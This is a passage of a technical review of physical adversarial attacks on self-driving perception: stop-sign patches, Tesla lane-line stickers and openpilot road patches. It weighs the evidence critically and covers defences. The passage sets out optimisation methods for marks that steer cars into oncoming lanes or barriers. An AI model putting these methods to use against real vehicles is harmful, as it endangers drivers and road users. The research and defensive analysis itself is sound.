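These estimates depend heavily on t, which nobody has measured precisely. The team showed signs for as little as one second, which was long enough, so t could be anything up to one second. The team averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. For the attack by Eykholt and colleagues on YOLO v2, the formula gives 20% at 35 mph if t is one second, but about 1% at 25 mph if t is half a second.

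Neither formula covers misclassification attacks, in which the car may read the sign correctly from one distance and wrongly from another. Wang and colleagues point out that the result then depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, the driver sees the speed limit the car read last. If it doesn't, the first reading stays, and a sticker that makes the car misread the sign only from far away would be enough.

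### Whether segments fail independently

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if success in one segment is independent of success in the others. That is unlikely for a sticker, since the pattern and the network are the same throughout the approach. Suppose x is 0.5 because the attack works in all five segments on half of the approaches and in none on the other half. Hiding and appearing then each succeed 50% of the time, while the formulas give 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for appearing. If segments tend to succeed or fail together, the formulas underestimate how often hiding succeeds and overestimate how often appearing does.

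Research on ordinary detection errors gives good reason to expect this. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, distinguishes errors by their cause. Errors that rain causes in successive images can be treated as independent once it is known to be raining, but errors caused by a car's reflective surface continue for as long as that car is in view. The errors a sticker causes are much more like those from the reflective surface.

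*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how much a tracker's assumption about missed detections can matter. In one example, a tracker is 99.9% sure that a vehicle exists when the detector misses it three times in a row. If the tracker assumes that misses are independent and each has a 5% chance, its confidence falls to 11%. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, its confidence falls only to 87.5%.

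*AdROD* (2026), a study of a defence for detectors, tested a patch on a stop sign outdoors. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It hid the sign in 78% of images between 12 and 8 metres, in all images between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% at closer range. A car with spatial memorisation would have stored the sign before the patch began to work.

The all-or-nothing results on the four cars also count against independence, at least between runs. If every run had the same 6.67% chance of success, three successes out of three would occur in about one of every 3,400 combinations, but they occurred in two of 30. Whether a pattern works on a particular car's network evidently matters far more than chance differences between runs.

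In the same tests, if the fooled car could detect a stop sign from 30 metres and needed one second to memorise it, it had about 13 chances to memorise the sign on each run, or 39 over three runs. If the segments were independent, a pattern would need to work in about 98% of them to have even odds of hiding the sign on all three runs. The two patterns must have been almost perfect on that car, or their successes must have come in long stretches. In either case, an average rate from other detectors would not have predicted the result.

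The six research detectors show a similar split. Applying the formula to the average rates of the attack by Eykholt and colleagues in each distance band gives less than the 6.6% that the attack scored on YOLO v2, but the reported estimate is 14.5%. The difference is probably because the attack hid the sign from one or two detectors at nearly every distance and rarely from the rest.

The exact system-level percentages deserve little trust, but the main conclusion still holds. A hiding attack can't succeed more often overall than it does in its weakest segment, however the segments depend on each other. On YOLO v2, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in only 10% of images at distances of 5 to 10 metres.

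### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Distance also matters because a car must detect a stop sign early enough to brake. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same three hiding attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They filmed printed signs at the roadside from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them in nine distance bands. They then used a driving simulator that randomly dropped detections to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a path planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and the speed controller from openpilot.

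The team tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs each. At speeds where the car stopped properly for an unaltered sign, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line. They failed because the tracker registered the sign before the car had to start braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres away, YOLO v3 still found the sign altered by Zhao and colleagues in 90.4% of images.

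The highest frame-level rate in this study, 71.2% for the attack by Eykholt and colleagues on YOLO v2, is also inflated. Beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 didn't detect the unaltered sign either, yet all five distance bands in that range count as near-perfect successes for the attack. Within 20 metres, the average success rate is about 35%. The 56.8% in the table above comes from the same measurements and includes two of the bands beyond 20 metres. These bands barely affect the system-level estimate, because multiplying by a rate near 100% changes little.

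Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking. Their method, SysAdv, optimises the pattern only for distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the last point for braking. It also weights each apparent size of the sign by how often that size occurs in the camera images, whereas earlier attacks weighted all sizes equally. A sign of width L at distance D is s = fL/D wide in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of images in which the sign has a given size is therefore proportional to 1/s². For example, the sign is about 40 pixels wide in four times as many images as it is about 80 pixels wide.

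With both changes, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLO v5, that share rose from zero to 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph, although the attack's overall success rate on individual frames rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. At 25 mph, the car crossed the line in only 10% of runs, even after a further adjustment to the pattern. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the attack is stronger.

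The original attacks' zero violation rate depends on the car's settings. When the team varied the tracker and the braking at 35 mph, the original attack by Jia and colleagues caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking.

Dropping detections at random also favours the car. One tracker setting from Apollo deletes a sign after six missed images in a row. If an attack hides the sign in a random half of the images, any given run of six has a 1.6% chance of being all misses. The tracker loses the sign far more easily if the misses come in long stretches. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found the same effect in simulated car-following, where a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. The simulations are therefore better evidence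 that timing matters than that the original attacks are harmless. The attackers also had white-box access, and nobody in the study tested a production car.

### Later tests with the whole driving loop

Later studies have also used closed-loop simulation, in which the car's reactions change what its camera sees next. They support the point about timing for false signs too. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, the car stopped every time for DiffSign's false stop sign but never for three older patterns, which the software detected only at short range, too late to affect the car's driving. One successful segment may be enough to put a false sign on a display, but it has to come early enough to make a car stop, so the longer range that looked worthless under the system-level measure is valuable here.

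A false detection may also have to last before the car reacts to it. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a pedestrian wore a shirt with a false stop-sign pattern disguised as a red flower. The driving software reported more stop signs than with a plain shirt, but the car didn't stop for one in any of ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern and kept pace with the car, it stopped in five of ten runs. The pattern itself may have contributed little, since the car also stopped in three of ten runs when the pair wore an ordinary picture of the flower, and in one when they wore plain shirts.

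Attacks that hide signs are more dangerous at higher speeds. The simulated car in *AdROD* began to stop only after at least three detections within a short time, two of them in consecutive images. This rule keeps brief false detections from stopping the car, but it also makes real signs easier to hide. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a SysAdv patch on the sign and no defence, it missed more stops as its speed increased. At 40 km/h, it missed more than 10% of stops even when the patch's brightness fully matched that of its surroundings, which weakens the attack.

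Some dramatic results come from simpler set-ups. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car drove past an altered stop sign, but it was travelling at 85 km/h and used a simple rule that applied the brakes once the detector's confidence passed a threshold. *RACF* (2026) found that an attack's success depended mainly on how much of the sign the patch covered. Its main tests used patches over at least 90% of the sign, and an attacker who can cover that much hardly needs an optimised pattern.

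Other parts of the software can override a fooled network's output. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition, with white-box access to their networks. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it off course changed the direction that two of the networks predicted, but the cars stayed on course. The programs compared the prediction with a route of GPS points and used the route's direction if the two differed too much. After the team switched off these rules in one program, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. In the other, the car still held its course, probably because of the steering controller. Lane centring doesn't need a planned route, so a driver-assistance system may lack this protection.

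A simulated car running an altered stop sign is weak evidence that the attack worked unless the same car stops for a normal sign. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues checked 27 driving programs and found only one that stopped properly at stop signs and drove on where there were none. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested standard planning programs on 29 kinds of traffic-sign scenario with no attack. The programs both obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of runs. They had not been given the traffic rules explicitly. After one of them was trained on examples of correct driving, its rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

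## Marks on the road that a car takes for a lane line

A false-lane attack places marks on the road that a lane-centring system mistakes for a lane line. An attacker could also alter a real line so that the system no longer detects it. The system may then still have the other line to follow, or it can hand the steering back to the driver. When it detects an extra line, however, nothing prompts it to stop steering, so it may follow that line.

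*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides lane attacks into objects placed on the road, such as stickers and traffic cones, and patterns cast onto it, such as projected lines and shadows, which leave nothing behind. In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, reported the best-known case on a production car, which used stickers. Members of the lab and university researchers then studied the weakness in more detail in *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2021). Both publications concern a Tesla Model S running software from 2018, so they describe the car as it was then.

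### How the 2018 Tesla found its lanes

For each camera image, the car's main neural network produced a 640 × 416 grid of values, each giving its confidence that a lane line ran through that spot. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, conventional code then searched the grid for lines, placed control points along them to define their curves, filtered out false detections and identified each line's type.

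The software added the resulting lines to a continually updated map of the surroundings, which also held the road edges and a history of earlier lanes. The controller located the car on this map and chose its course. The code checked some of the map's values to keep out detection errors, but in the lab's road test the steering still depended entirely on the lines the camera found.

Lane detection also depended on a single camera. Jing and colleagues parked the car in front of a clear line and covered its three front cameras in different combinations. The software lost the line whenever they covered the main camera, and covering the other two had no effect.

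### Erasing a line and inventing one

To test altered images, the lab ran its own code on the car's computer. The code replaced each camera image with an altered one just before the network received it, and then read the grid the network produced.

The lab first tried to erase a line. Strong noise over the left lane line removed it from the output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches around the line also worked, and when the lab put patches on a real road, the left line disappeared from the car's display. The lab expected a driver to notice even the smallest change that worked. It concluded that an attacker would struggle to hide a line from a moving Tesla with inconspicuous marks.

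Creating a false lane line took much less. Three tiny squares added to a camera image made the software report one with high confidence. The lab then put small stickers on the ground at a junction, where the painted lines stop, and let the car cross with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring function, switched on.

The car's software treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane, and the car followed them to the left. The centre line on the far side of the junction, which should have been on the car's left, was then on its right, and the software treated it as the right-hand edge of the lane. The stickers therefore had to misdirect the car only while it crossed the junction, because the real centre line then kept it in the oncoming lane.

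### The remote steering hack

The 2019 report also shows the team steering the car with a gamepad, in a separate attack that did not involve the camera or the neural network. The team broke into the Autopilot computer over a wireless connection and replaced the steering commands sent to the power steering. This worked when the car was parked and at high speed with cruise control on.

An attacker would have to break into the victim's car to do this, and in 2018 Tesla released a software update that closed the security hole the lab had used. The lane attack requires no access to the victim's car. The lab used its control of its own car to study the network and test altered images, but any other car with the same software could then encounter the same stickers. Closing the security hole would therefore not have changed how a car responded to them.

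### Searching for a faint mark and a strong line

The stickers of 2019 showed that a false line was possible. Jing and colleagues then looked for marks that people would be least likely to notice, and scored each candidate x by a ratio:

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_mark(x)

V_lane, the strength of the false line, is the sum of the network's confidence values along that line. V_mark, the visibility of the mark, is the sum of the brightness the mark adds to all the pixels it covers in the camera image. A mark that produces no false line scores zero.

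The highest-scoring mark is not necessarily the one most likely to steer the car, because the score is the sum of the values along the false line divided by the mark's visibility. A mark that brightens 100 pixels by 10 levels each has a visibility of 1,000. If the values along the false line add up to 300,000, the score is 300. Brightening the same pixels by 20 levels doubles the visibility to 2,000. If the sum then rises to 400,000, the score falls to 200, although the car detects a stronger line.

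The ratio is also a rough guide to what people notice. Under this formula, a small bright mark can count as equally visible as a large faint one, and a mark counts as less visible farther away because it covers fewer pixels. The paper reports no test of whether drivers noticed the marks.

The team described each mark by its properties on the ground and used a model of the camera to calculate which pixels it would cover. This made it possible to reproduce a digital result on a real road. With only black-box access to the network, it compared five search methods that need nothing but the score:

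- Beetle antennae search tests two points on opposite sides of a candidate and moves towards the better one.
- Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates that share their best results.
- Beetle swarm optimisation combines these two methods.
- An artificial bee colony sends more searchers to the areas around high-scoring candidates.
- Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, but less and less often as the search goes on.

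Particle swarm optimisation found the highest scores. It updates each property of a candidate as follows:

new step = w × old step + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

Here x is the property's current value, p is its value in the best mark this candidate has found so far, and g is its value in the best mark any candidate has found. The terms r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The team set w to 0.3. For example, suppose a mark's added brightness is 20, its last step was −2, p is 16 and g is 12. If both random numbers are 0.5, the new step is −0.6 − 2 − 4 = −6.6, and the added brightness becomes 13.4.

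The team also tried a simpler method, which started with a large mark and adjusted one property at a time. This raised the score from 24 to 369 in 1,262 trials, while the particle swarm reached 450 in 87. The simple method was slower largely because it used very fine steps, spending 1,001 trials on a single property. The swarm's higher final score is better evidence in its favor than its speed, because it suggests that the best value of one property depends on the others. Speed hardly matters to an attacker here, since at about a second per trial even the simple method would take only some 20 minutes. Getting images into and out of the car's computer was the harder part.

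### Five scenes and a road test

The team repeated the search on camera images of five places. In each, the software at first detected no line on the side where the team wanted one. A suitable mark made the software detect a false line in all five.

| Scene | Best score |
|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground with nothing else in view | 579 |
| Underground garage with clean ground and dim light | 563 |
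| Clean, dark ground with other objects in view | 315 |
| Clean, bright ground with other objects in view | 177 |
| Corner with dirty, bright ground and other objects in view | 108 |

These scores measure the strength of the false line relative to the mark, not how often an attack would succeed. The marks were very faint, adding only about 3% to 11% of the full brightness range. Dirt and clutter clearly made the attack harder, and public roads are rarely as clean as the first scene.

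For the physical tests, the team put stickers on the ground and recorded the network's output as the car drove towards them. The false line appeared over much of the approach, in bright and dark surroundings, and a single sticker was enough to produce it. Stickers at an angle to the road gave a weaker line, which makes the attack harder because the line has to lead away from the car's proper course.

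These stickers were white because the team could not accurately reproduce the small increases in brightness that its search had found. The physical tests therefore show that the car responded to small marks, but they do not show whether it would respond to marks as faint as the digital ones. The paper calls the stickers hard to notice, based on a photograph taken from the driver's position.

The team then repeated the crossroads demonstration. With Autosteer on and an average speed above 40 km/h, the car swerved as the false line appeared in the network's output. It moved 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane and continued there without anyone touching the controls.

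The stickers are by far the most likely cause of the swerve, because it began when the false line appeared and followed that line's direction. But neither publication gives a success rate for the crossroads or reports how the car crossed the same junction without stickers, and a car with no lines ahead of it might have wandered anyway. The two demonstrations also used the same car model and software version, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence.

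### How long the driver had

Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not have reacted in time. They estimate that the car moved 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, and they cite reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events.

The whole swerve must take longer than 0.918 seconds. To move 5.1 metres sideways in that time from a straight course, a car would need a constant sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², or 1.2 times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can normally provide. A car travelling at 40 km/h and already at 30 degrees to its lane would move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds. If the team calculated the figure that way, it left out the time the car needs to turn.

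At a brisk but realistic 3 m/s², the same movement takes at least 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacted after 1.35 seconds would start to correct when the car was about 2.7 metres off course. An attentive driver therefore had a better chance than the paper suggests, but the car could still have been partly in the oncoming lane before the driver reacted.

### A detector that was too sensitive

*Too Good to Be Safe* argues that the network failed because it was so sensitive to lane lines that it detected them in marks that hardly resembled a line. In its 2019 report, the lab had already suspected that Tesla trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines so that it would cope with real roads. Such training would explain why a real line was hard to erase, and it would also make the network prone to detect a whole line from a few fragments.

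Suppose lane-detection software gives worn lines confidence values between 0.5 and 0.7, and gives an attacker's stickers 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the software detects every worn line but also accepts the stickers. Raising the threshold to 0.65 makes it reject the stickers, but it then misses many of the worn lines. Because worn lines are common and attackers are rare, a carmaker has good reason to choose the lower threshold.

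The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. Nobody outside Tesla could inspect the training data or retrain the network without the broken lines to see whether the weakness disappeared. The contrast between erasing and inventing lane lines also rests on a few attempts from 2019. Jing and colleagues left erasing existing lines for future work, so the lab never searched for the least visible way to erase a line as thoroughly as it searched for ways to invent one.

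A detector could avoid the trade-off if it used more than a line's strength. Jing and colleagues suggest rejecting lines that are much smaller than normal or that turn too sharply, and adding images of attack marks to the training data. They didn't test either idea. A size rule could make the detector miss badly worn lines again, since these may survive only as small pieces.

Sensitivity only partly explains what happened at the crossroads, because the controller also followed the false line even though it led to the wrong side of the road. A less sensitive network would have ignored a few stickers, but it would still have accepted a well-painted line in the same place. According to the 2019 report, the car could have disregarded the line if it had detected that it led into the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues therefore propose that the controller also use oncoming traffic, radar and satellite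 positioning.

### Stickers where the road had no lines

Sato and colleagues raised a different objection, that the lab had placed its stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, whereas lane centring is designed for roads that have them. The conditions for which a function is designed are called its operational design domain. Tesla's manuals support the objection, since they describe Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways with a central divider, clear markings and no cross traffic, which excludes a crossroads.

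Sato and colleagues also tested false lines on roads that have real ones. They took 40 recorded drives and digitally added a straight white line to the road, once to lead the car left and once to lead it right. For each of these 80 cases, they tried every line from a large set and kept the most successful. The attack counted as a success if openpilot would have steered the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds. It succeeded in two cases with the smallest area to draw in and in 43 with the largest.

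Real lane lines therefore seem to give considerable protection against small marks. The test marks were full white lines, far more visible than the lab's stickers, and the team picked the most effective ones afterwards, so the results are close to an upper limit for this kind of attack on openpilot. The results can't show what the 2018 Tesla would have done, because openpilot used a different network. Optimised road patches succeeded more often on the same drives.

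However, drivers use lane centring outside its intended conditions, and the cars don't prevent it. According to a letter to NHTSA from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, Tesla had argued that such limits don't apply to Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment" (NTSB, 2021). The board disagreed, pointing out that Level 2 systems can already determine from a car's location and the type of road whether the road is suitable. It also partly blamed the lack of safeguards against use on unsuitable roads for a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, which closely resembled an earlier one in Williston.

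NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes, of which the regulator found 467 relevant to its investigation. In 145 of those, the car left a slippery road, and NHTSA cites such crashes as use outside Tesla's recommendations. It concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system with "permissive operating capabilities", and that misuse was foreseeable.

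These crashes show that a carmaker can't assume its system will run only where the manual recommends, though they are not evidence that marks on the road mislead cars. The objection still applies to the lab's demonstration, because the stickers exposed a weakness at a junction that the car should perhaps not have crossed on its own. That is little evidence of a similar weakness on a well-marked motorway.

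### Later Tesla software

When Jing and colleagues reported their results, Tesla confirmed that the marks could change the car's behaviour but stressed that drivers must pay full attention. It mentioned no plan for a fix. Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars with Autopilot dealt with driver warnings and confusion about which mode was active. NHTSA's description of the remedy includes no change to lane detection.

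Neither Keen Lab study covers any software version after 2018.6.1. Stickers designed for the 2018 network may have no effect on Tesla's newer end-to-end system, Full Self-Driving. The old explanation, that separate code follows a false line on a map, may not apply to that system either.

The newer system still sometimes ends up on the wrong side of the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports that cars had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured. No attacker is known to have caused these errors, and the reports don't establish whether road markings played a part.

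Research on other systems suggests that false lines remain a problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) used a projector to cast false lane lines onto a track, which caused large steering deviations in a test vehicle. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested lane detectors on simulated shadows, reflections, tyre marks and other illusions. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average and by 7.20% with shadows, and some of the illusions led openpilot to make wrong decisions in simulated driving. These averages combine invented lines with real lines that the detectors missed, so they don't show whether newer detectors are still too sensitive in the way the 2018 Tesla was.

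## Road patches that shift the detected lane

Keen Security Lab's stickers misled a Tesla where the road had no lane lines. Sato and colleagues, who had white-box access to openpilot, attacked it on clearly marked roads. Their Dirty Road Patch looks like a stained asphalt repair. The real lane lines stay visible on the patch, but openpilot detects them as bending to one side.

### Why the error has to last

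Sato and colleagues studied a car with a limit on how fast its steering could change, so one misread image could move it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The movement builds up quickly if every image shifts the steering in the same direction, because the steering angle then grows in proportion to time, the change of heading with the square of time, and the sideways movement with the cube. For an ordinary family car at 45 mph, a rough calculation gives a sideways movement of 8 centimetres after half a second and 65 centimetres after a full second.

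Openpilot processed 20 images a second, and an attack had to fool it on consecutive images for most of a second. Once the patch steers the car left, the next image shows the road from further left and at a slightly different angle. A pattern designed for the view from an undisturbed car would stop matching the camera's view as soon as it began to work.

The team therefore predicted how the view would actually change, and compared this method with expectation over transformation, which simulates random changes. With the largest patch area, the predictive method succeeded in 100% of cases and expectation over transformation in 50%. When the area was a third as long, the rates were 66% and 0%.

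### Predicting images that the attack will change

The method needs a recording of one ordinary drive along the road. It then works through the recording image by image:

1. The software converts the image to a view from above and adds the patch.
2. It shifts and rotates this view to match where the attacked car would be by now, then converts it back to the driver's view.
3. Openpilot's own code detects the lane in the new image and calculates a steering angle.
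4. A motion model uses that angle to calculate the car's next position and heading, which step 2 needs for the next image.

The motion model treats the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and needs little more than the speed, the steering angle and the distance between the axles. If it places the attacked car 10 centimetres to the left of the recorded one and turned 1 degree further left, the software shifts the recorded view by 10 centimetres and rotates it by 1 degree. This is much faster than building a three-dimensional copy of the road, which matters because the search repeats the whole process many times.

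### Bending the path

Since the search can't trace the steering angle back to the pixels, it targets the path that the controller tries to follow. Leaving out the penalty for a conspicuous pattern, the quantity they push up or down is:

f = sum over images t and distances d of ρₜ′(d)

Here ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the desired path at distance d ahead in image t, and ρₜ′(d) is its slope. A straight path along the lane has a slope of zero everywhere. If the path drifts half a metre to the left over the next 10 metres, its average slope there is 0.05. Increasing the slopes toward the left or right bends the path in that direction.

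In the attack's calculation, the path is the average of two curves fitted to the left and right lane lines. If a patch moves the left curve by 40 centimetres at some distance and leaves the right one alone, the path moves by 20 centimetres at that distance. The patch can therefore shift the path by moving either curve or both.

For each image, the search calculates how every pixel of the patch affects the slopes. It averages these results in the view from above, giving more weight to images in which the patch fills more pixels, and then adjusts the pattern. The new pattern changes the simulated drive, so the software must predict the images again before the next adjustment. The team also added random errors to the car's position and blurred the patch so that the pattern would not depend on a perfect prediction.

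The patch looks like a dirty repair because its pattern uses only shades of grey, brightens only part of the surface, and stays darker than the lane lines. Where the patch covers a real line, the software redraws it in its original place. A driver therefore sees the correct lane, which makes this a clearer case of an adversarial attack than McAfee's tape.

### Eighty cases from recorded drives

The main test used openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019, and 40 recorded clips from California, half from highways and half from local roads. For each clip, the team designed one patch to steer the car left and another to steer it right, making 80 cases.

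The team counted an attack as successful if it moved the car sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road within 2.5 seconds, which they took as an average driver's reaction time. At the strictest of three concealment settings, 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in an average of 0.903 seconds. At the other two settings, all attacks succeeded, in an average of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds.

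These times are close to the shortest that the steering limit allows. By the same rough calculation as before, a car needs at least about 0.8 seconds to move 0.735 metres sideways at 65 mph, or 0.285 metres at 45 mph. The patches evidently made the steering turn at nearly its maximum rate from the start.

The distances that define a successful attack are the gaps between the lane line and a centred car that is 2.13 metres wide including its mirrors. An attack therefore counts as successful when a mirror reaches the line and the wheels are still inside it, a smaller deviation than "driving out of the lane" suggests. But the car is still moving outwards, so the driver has to correct its heading as well as its position.

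The team used the same motion model in designing the patches and in evaluating them, which could make the attacks look more effective than they are. To check this, the team added errors at every control step during the test. Even when the car's position differed from the prediction by about a metre on average, 95% of the attacks succeeded. These errors were random, so the check doesn't cover a car that consistently responds more slowly than the model predicts.

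Sato and colleagues designed patches separately for two older versions of openpilot, and these succeeded in 90% and 100% of cases. When they tried patches from one version on another, 63% succeeded on average. The patches transferred well, but between networks from the same company that do the same job. This is little evidence of how they would work on a Tesla or a Cadillac, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test one.

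### From recorded drives to a real car

Each of the four tests covered a different part of the attack, and none combined a full-size patch, a moving car and a camera with the patch in view.

| Test | Patch | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Added digitally | Motion model | Reached the line in 97.5–100% of cases |
| Miniature road | Printed on paper | None, only a fixed camera | Steering command of 24.5° to the left |
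| Driving simulator | Part of the virtual road | Simulated | Hit a barrier or a truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry | None | Real | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

The miniature-road experiment tested whether the patch still worked after being printed and photographed. The digital patch was expected to produce a steering command of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the printed patch came close to that. Without the patch, the command was 0.9 degrees to the right. The command stayed above 20 degrees in 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest was 1,210 lux, about the level of an overcast midday. Bright sunlight is roughly 90 times stronger. Because the camera was stationary, the experiment shows success on individual frames, not on a moving car.

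In the simulator, openpilot 0.6.6 drove freely, with a patch almost twice as long as in the recorded drives. From 18 starting positions, the car hit a concrete barrier beside a highway after 0.97 seconds on average and an oncoming truck on a local road after 1.36 seconds. Without a patch, it stayed within about 2 centimetres of its course.

For the Camry runs, the team replaced the output of openpilot's lane-detection network with a sequence recorded in the simulator. The car drove at about 28 mph on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside its lane. It hit the boxes in every run that used the replayed output, five times with its front and five times with its side, but never touched them in ten normal runs.

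In the Camry runs, nothing after lane detection stopped the car. Lane departure warning gave no alert because it relied on the same false lines. The Camry's own collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. The runs are not evidence that a patch can fool a camera on the road, because the replayed output was fixed in advance, whereas a working network might have detected the real lines again as the car turned.

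Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota tuned the braking to act only when a collision was almost certain. The boxes may also have contributed, because cardboard reflects radar weakly. The car might have braked for a real vehicle in the same place. The abstract's claim that the attack caused collisions despite emergency braking is true of these boxes, but it is weak evidence about collisions with other traffic.

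### Cleaning the image or doubting the lane

The team tried five defences that alter the camera image before the network receives it: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, blurring and an autoencoder, which is a network that redraws its input. At settings mild enough that normal driving was never disrupted, 99% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch. Such defences were mostly designed to remove noise too faint to see, whereas the stains on a road patch are large and visible.

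Another approach is to make the rest of the software more cautious in case the network is fooled. Jiao, Liang and colleagues developed it with three of the patch's designers in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021). They noticed that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply near a patch. In response, openpilot relied more on a third output, the network's direct prediction of the path, but the patch bent that path too.

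Their system treats low confidence as an alarm and then estimates how uncertain each point of each line is:

σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model

The first part is a variance that the network outputs, which reflects noise in the image. For the second, the software runs the network 20 times, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off, and measures how much the outputs differ. The outputs tend to differ more when an image is unlike the training data.

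The software then moves each line inwards by its uncertainty. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines usually meet ahead and enclose a narrow triangle that the system treats as safe. The new path gives more weight to the more certain line. If the uncertainties total 30 along the left line and 10 along the right, the left line gets a weight of 0.25 and the right line 0.75. The system also slows the car and can reuse the highest-confidence lane reading from the last 0.35 seconds.

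In the simulator, patches moved a car running the original openpilot 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways and one running the modified version 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91%. On recorded images of a straight highway, the modification reduced the deviation by 66.8%, from more than 1.5 metres. A car that deviates by 0.4 metres stays inside a highway lane, but it would exceed the 0.285 metres that Sato and colleagues allow on a narrow local road.

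These results are promising against patches designed without knowledge of the defence. Jiao and colleagues don't report testing a patch designed to bend the detected lane while keeping the confidence high, which an attacker with white-box access would try next. They also don't report how often worn lines or glare would set off the alarm and slow the car unnecessarily.

### Four ways to detect a lane

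Some lane detectors may resist patches better than others. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compared one research model of each main type. SCNN classifies each pixel as part of a line or not. UltraFast locates at most one point per line in each row of the image. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve, and LaneATT starts from straight candidate lines and adjusts them.

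Lane detectors are usually scored by the share of points on a lane line that they place within 20 pixels of the correct position. This score is a poor measure of driving because a detected lane that bends away and steers the car off the road can score higher than one that is slightly shifted but parallel to the real lane, which can still guide the car well.

Sato and Chen therefore connected each detector to openpilot's steering controller and simulated 40 cases on recorded highway drives. They tested road patches with white-box access and drawn white lines with black-box access. A year later, in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022), they measured how far patches moved the car from the lane centre within one second, averaged over 100 cases. The table's attack columns give the share of cases in which the car moved at least 0.735 metres in the direction the attacker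 intended.

| Detector | Standard accuracy, no attack | Patch success | Drawn-line success | Average deviation with a patch (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 90% | 0.72 m |
| SCNN | 89% | 78% | 58% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 87% | 75% | 83% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 48% | 30% | 0.38 m |

Attacks worked best on the most accurate detector and worst on the least accurate. LaneATT's weakness to drawn lines may come from its use of straight lane candidates, which a straight white stripe fits well. Real lane lines protected LaneATT much less than they seemed to protect openpilot.

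PolyLaneNet is less robust than its lead suggests. It tends to output straight lines because most lines in its training data were straight, which helps on a straight highway with or without a patch. Drawn lines designed on LaneATT pushed the car out of its lane in one direction or the other in 90% of cases when tested on PolyLaneNet, compared with 48% for lines designed on PolyLaneNet itself. The search on PolyLaneNet apparently often failed to find effective attacks, although they existed. Openpilot's own detector also fitted curves, and patches fooled it almost every time.

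Even with no attack, the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's course in 5% of cases with PolyLaneNet and in 20% to 30% with the other detectors. All four had been trained on a different collection of road images from the one used in the test. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to test a detector than about which type a carmaker should choose.

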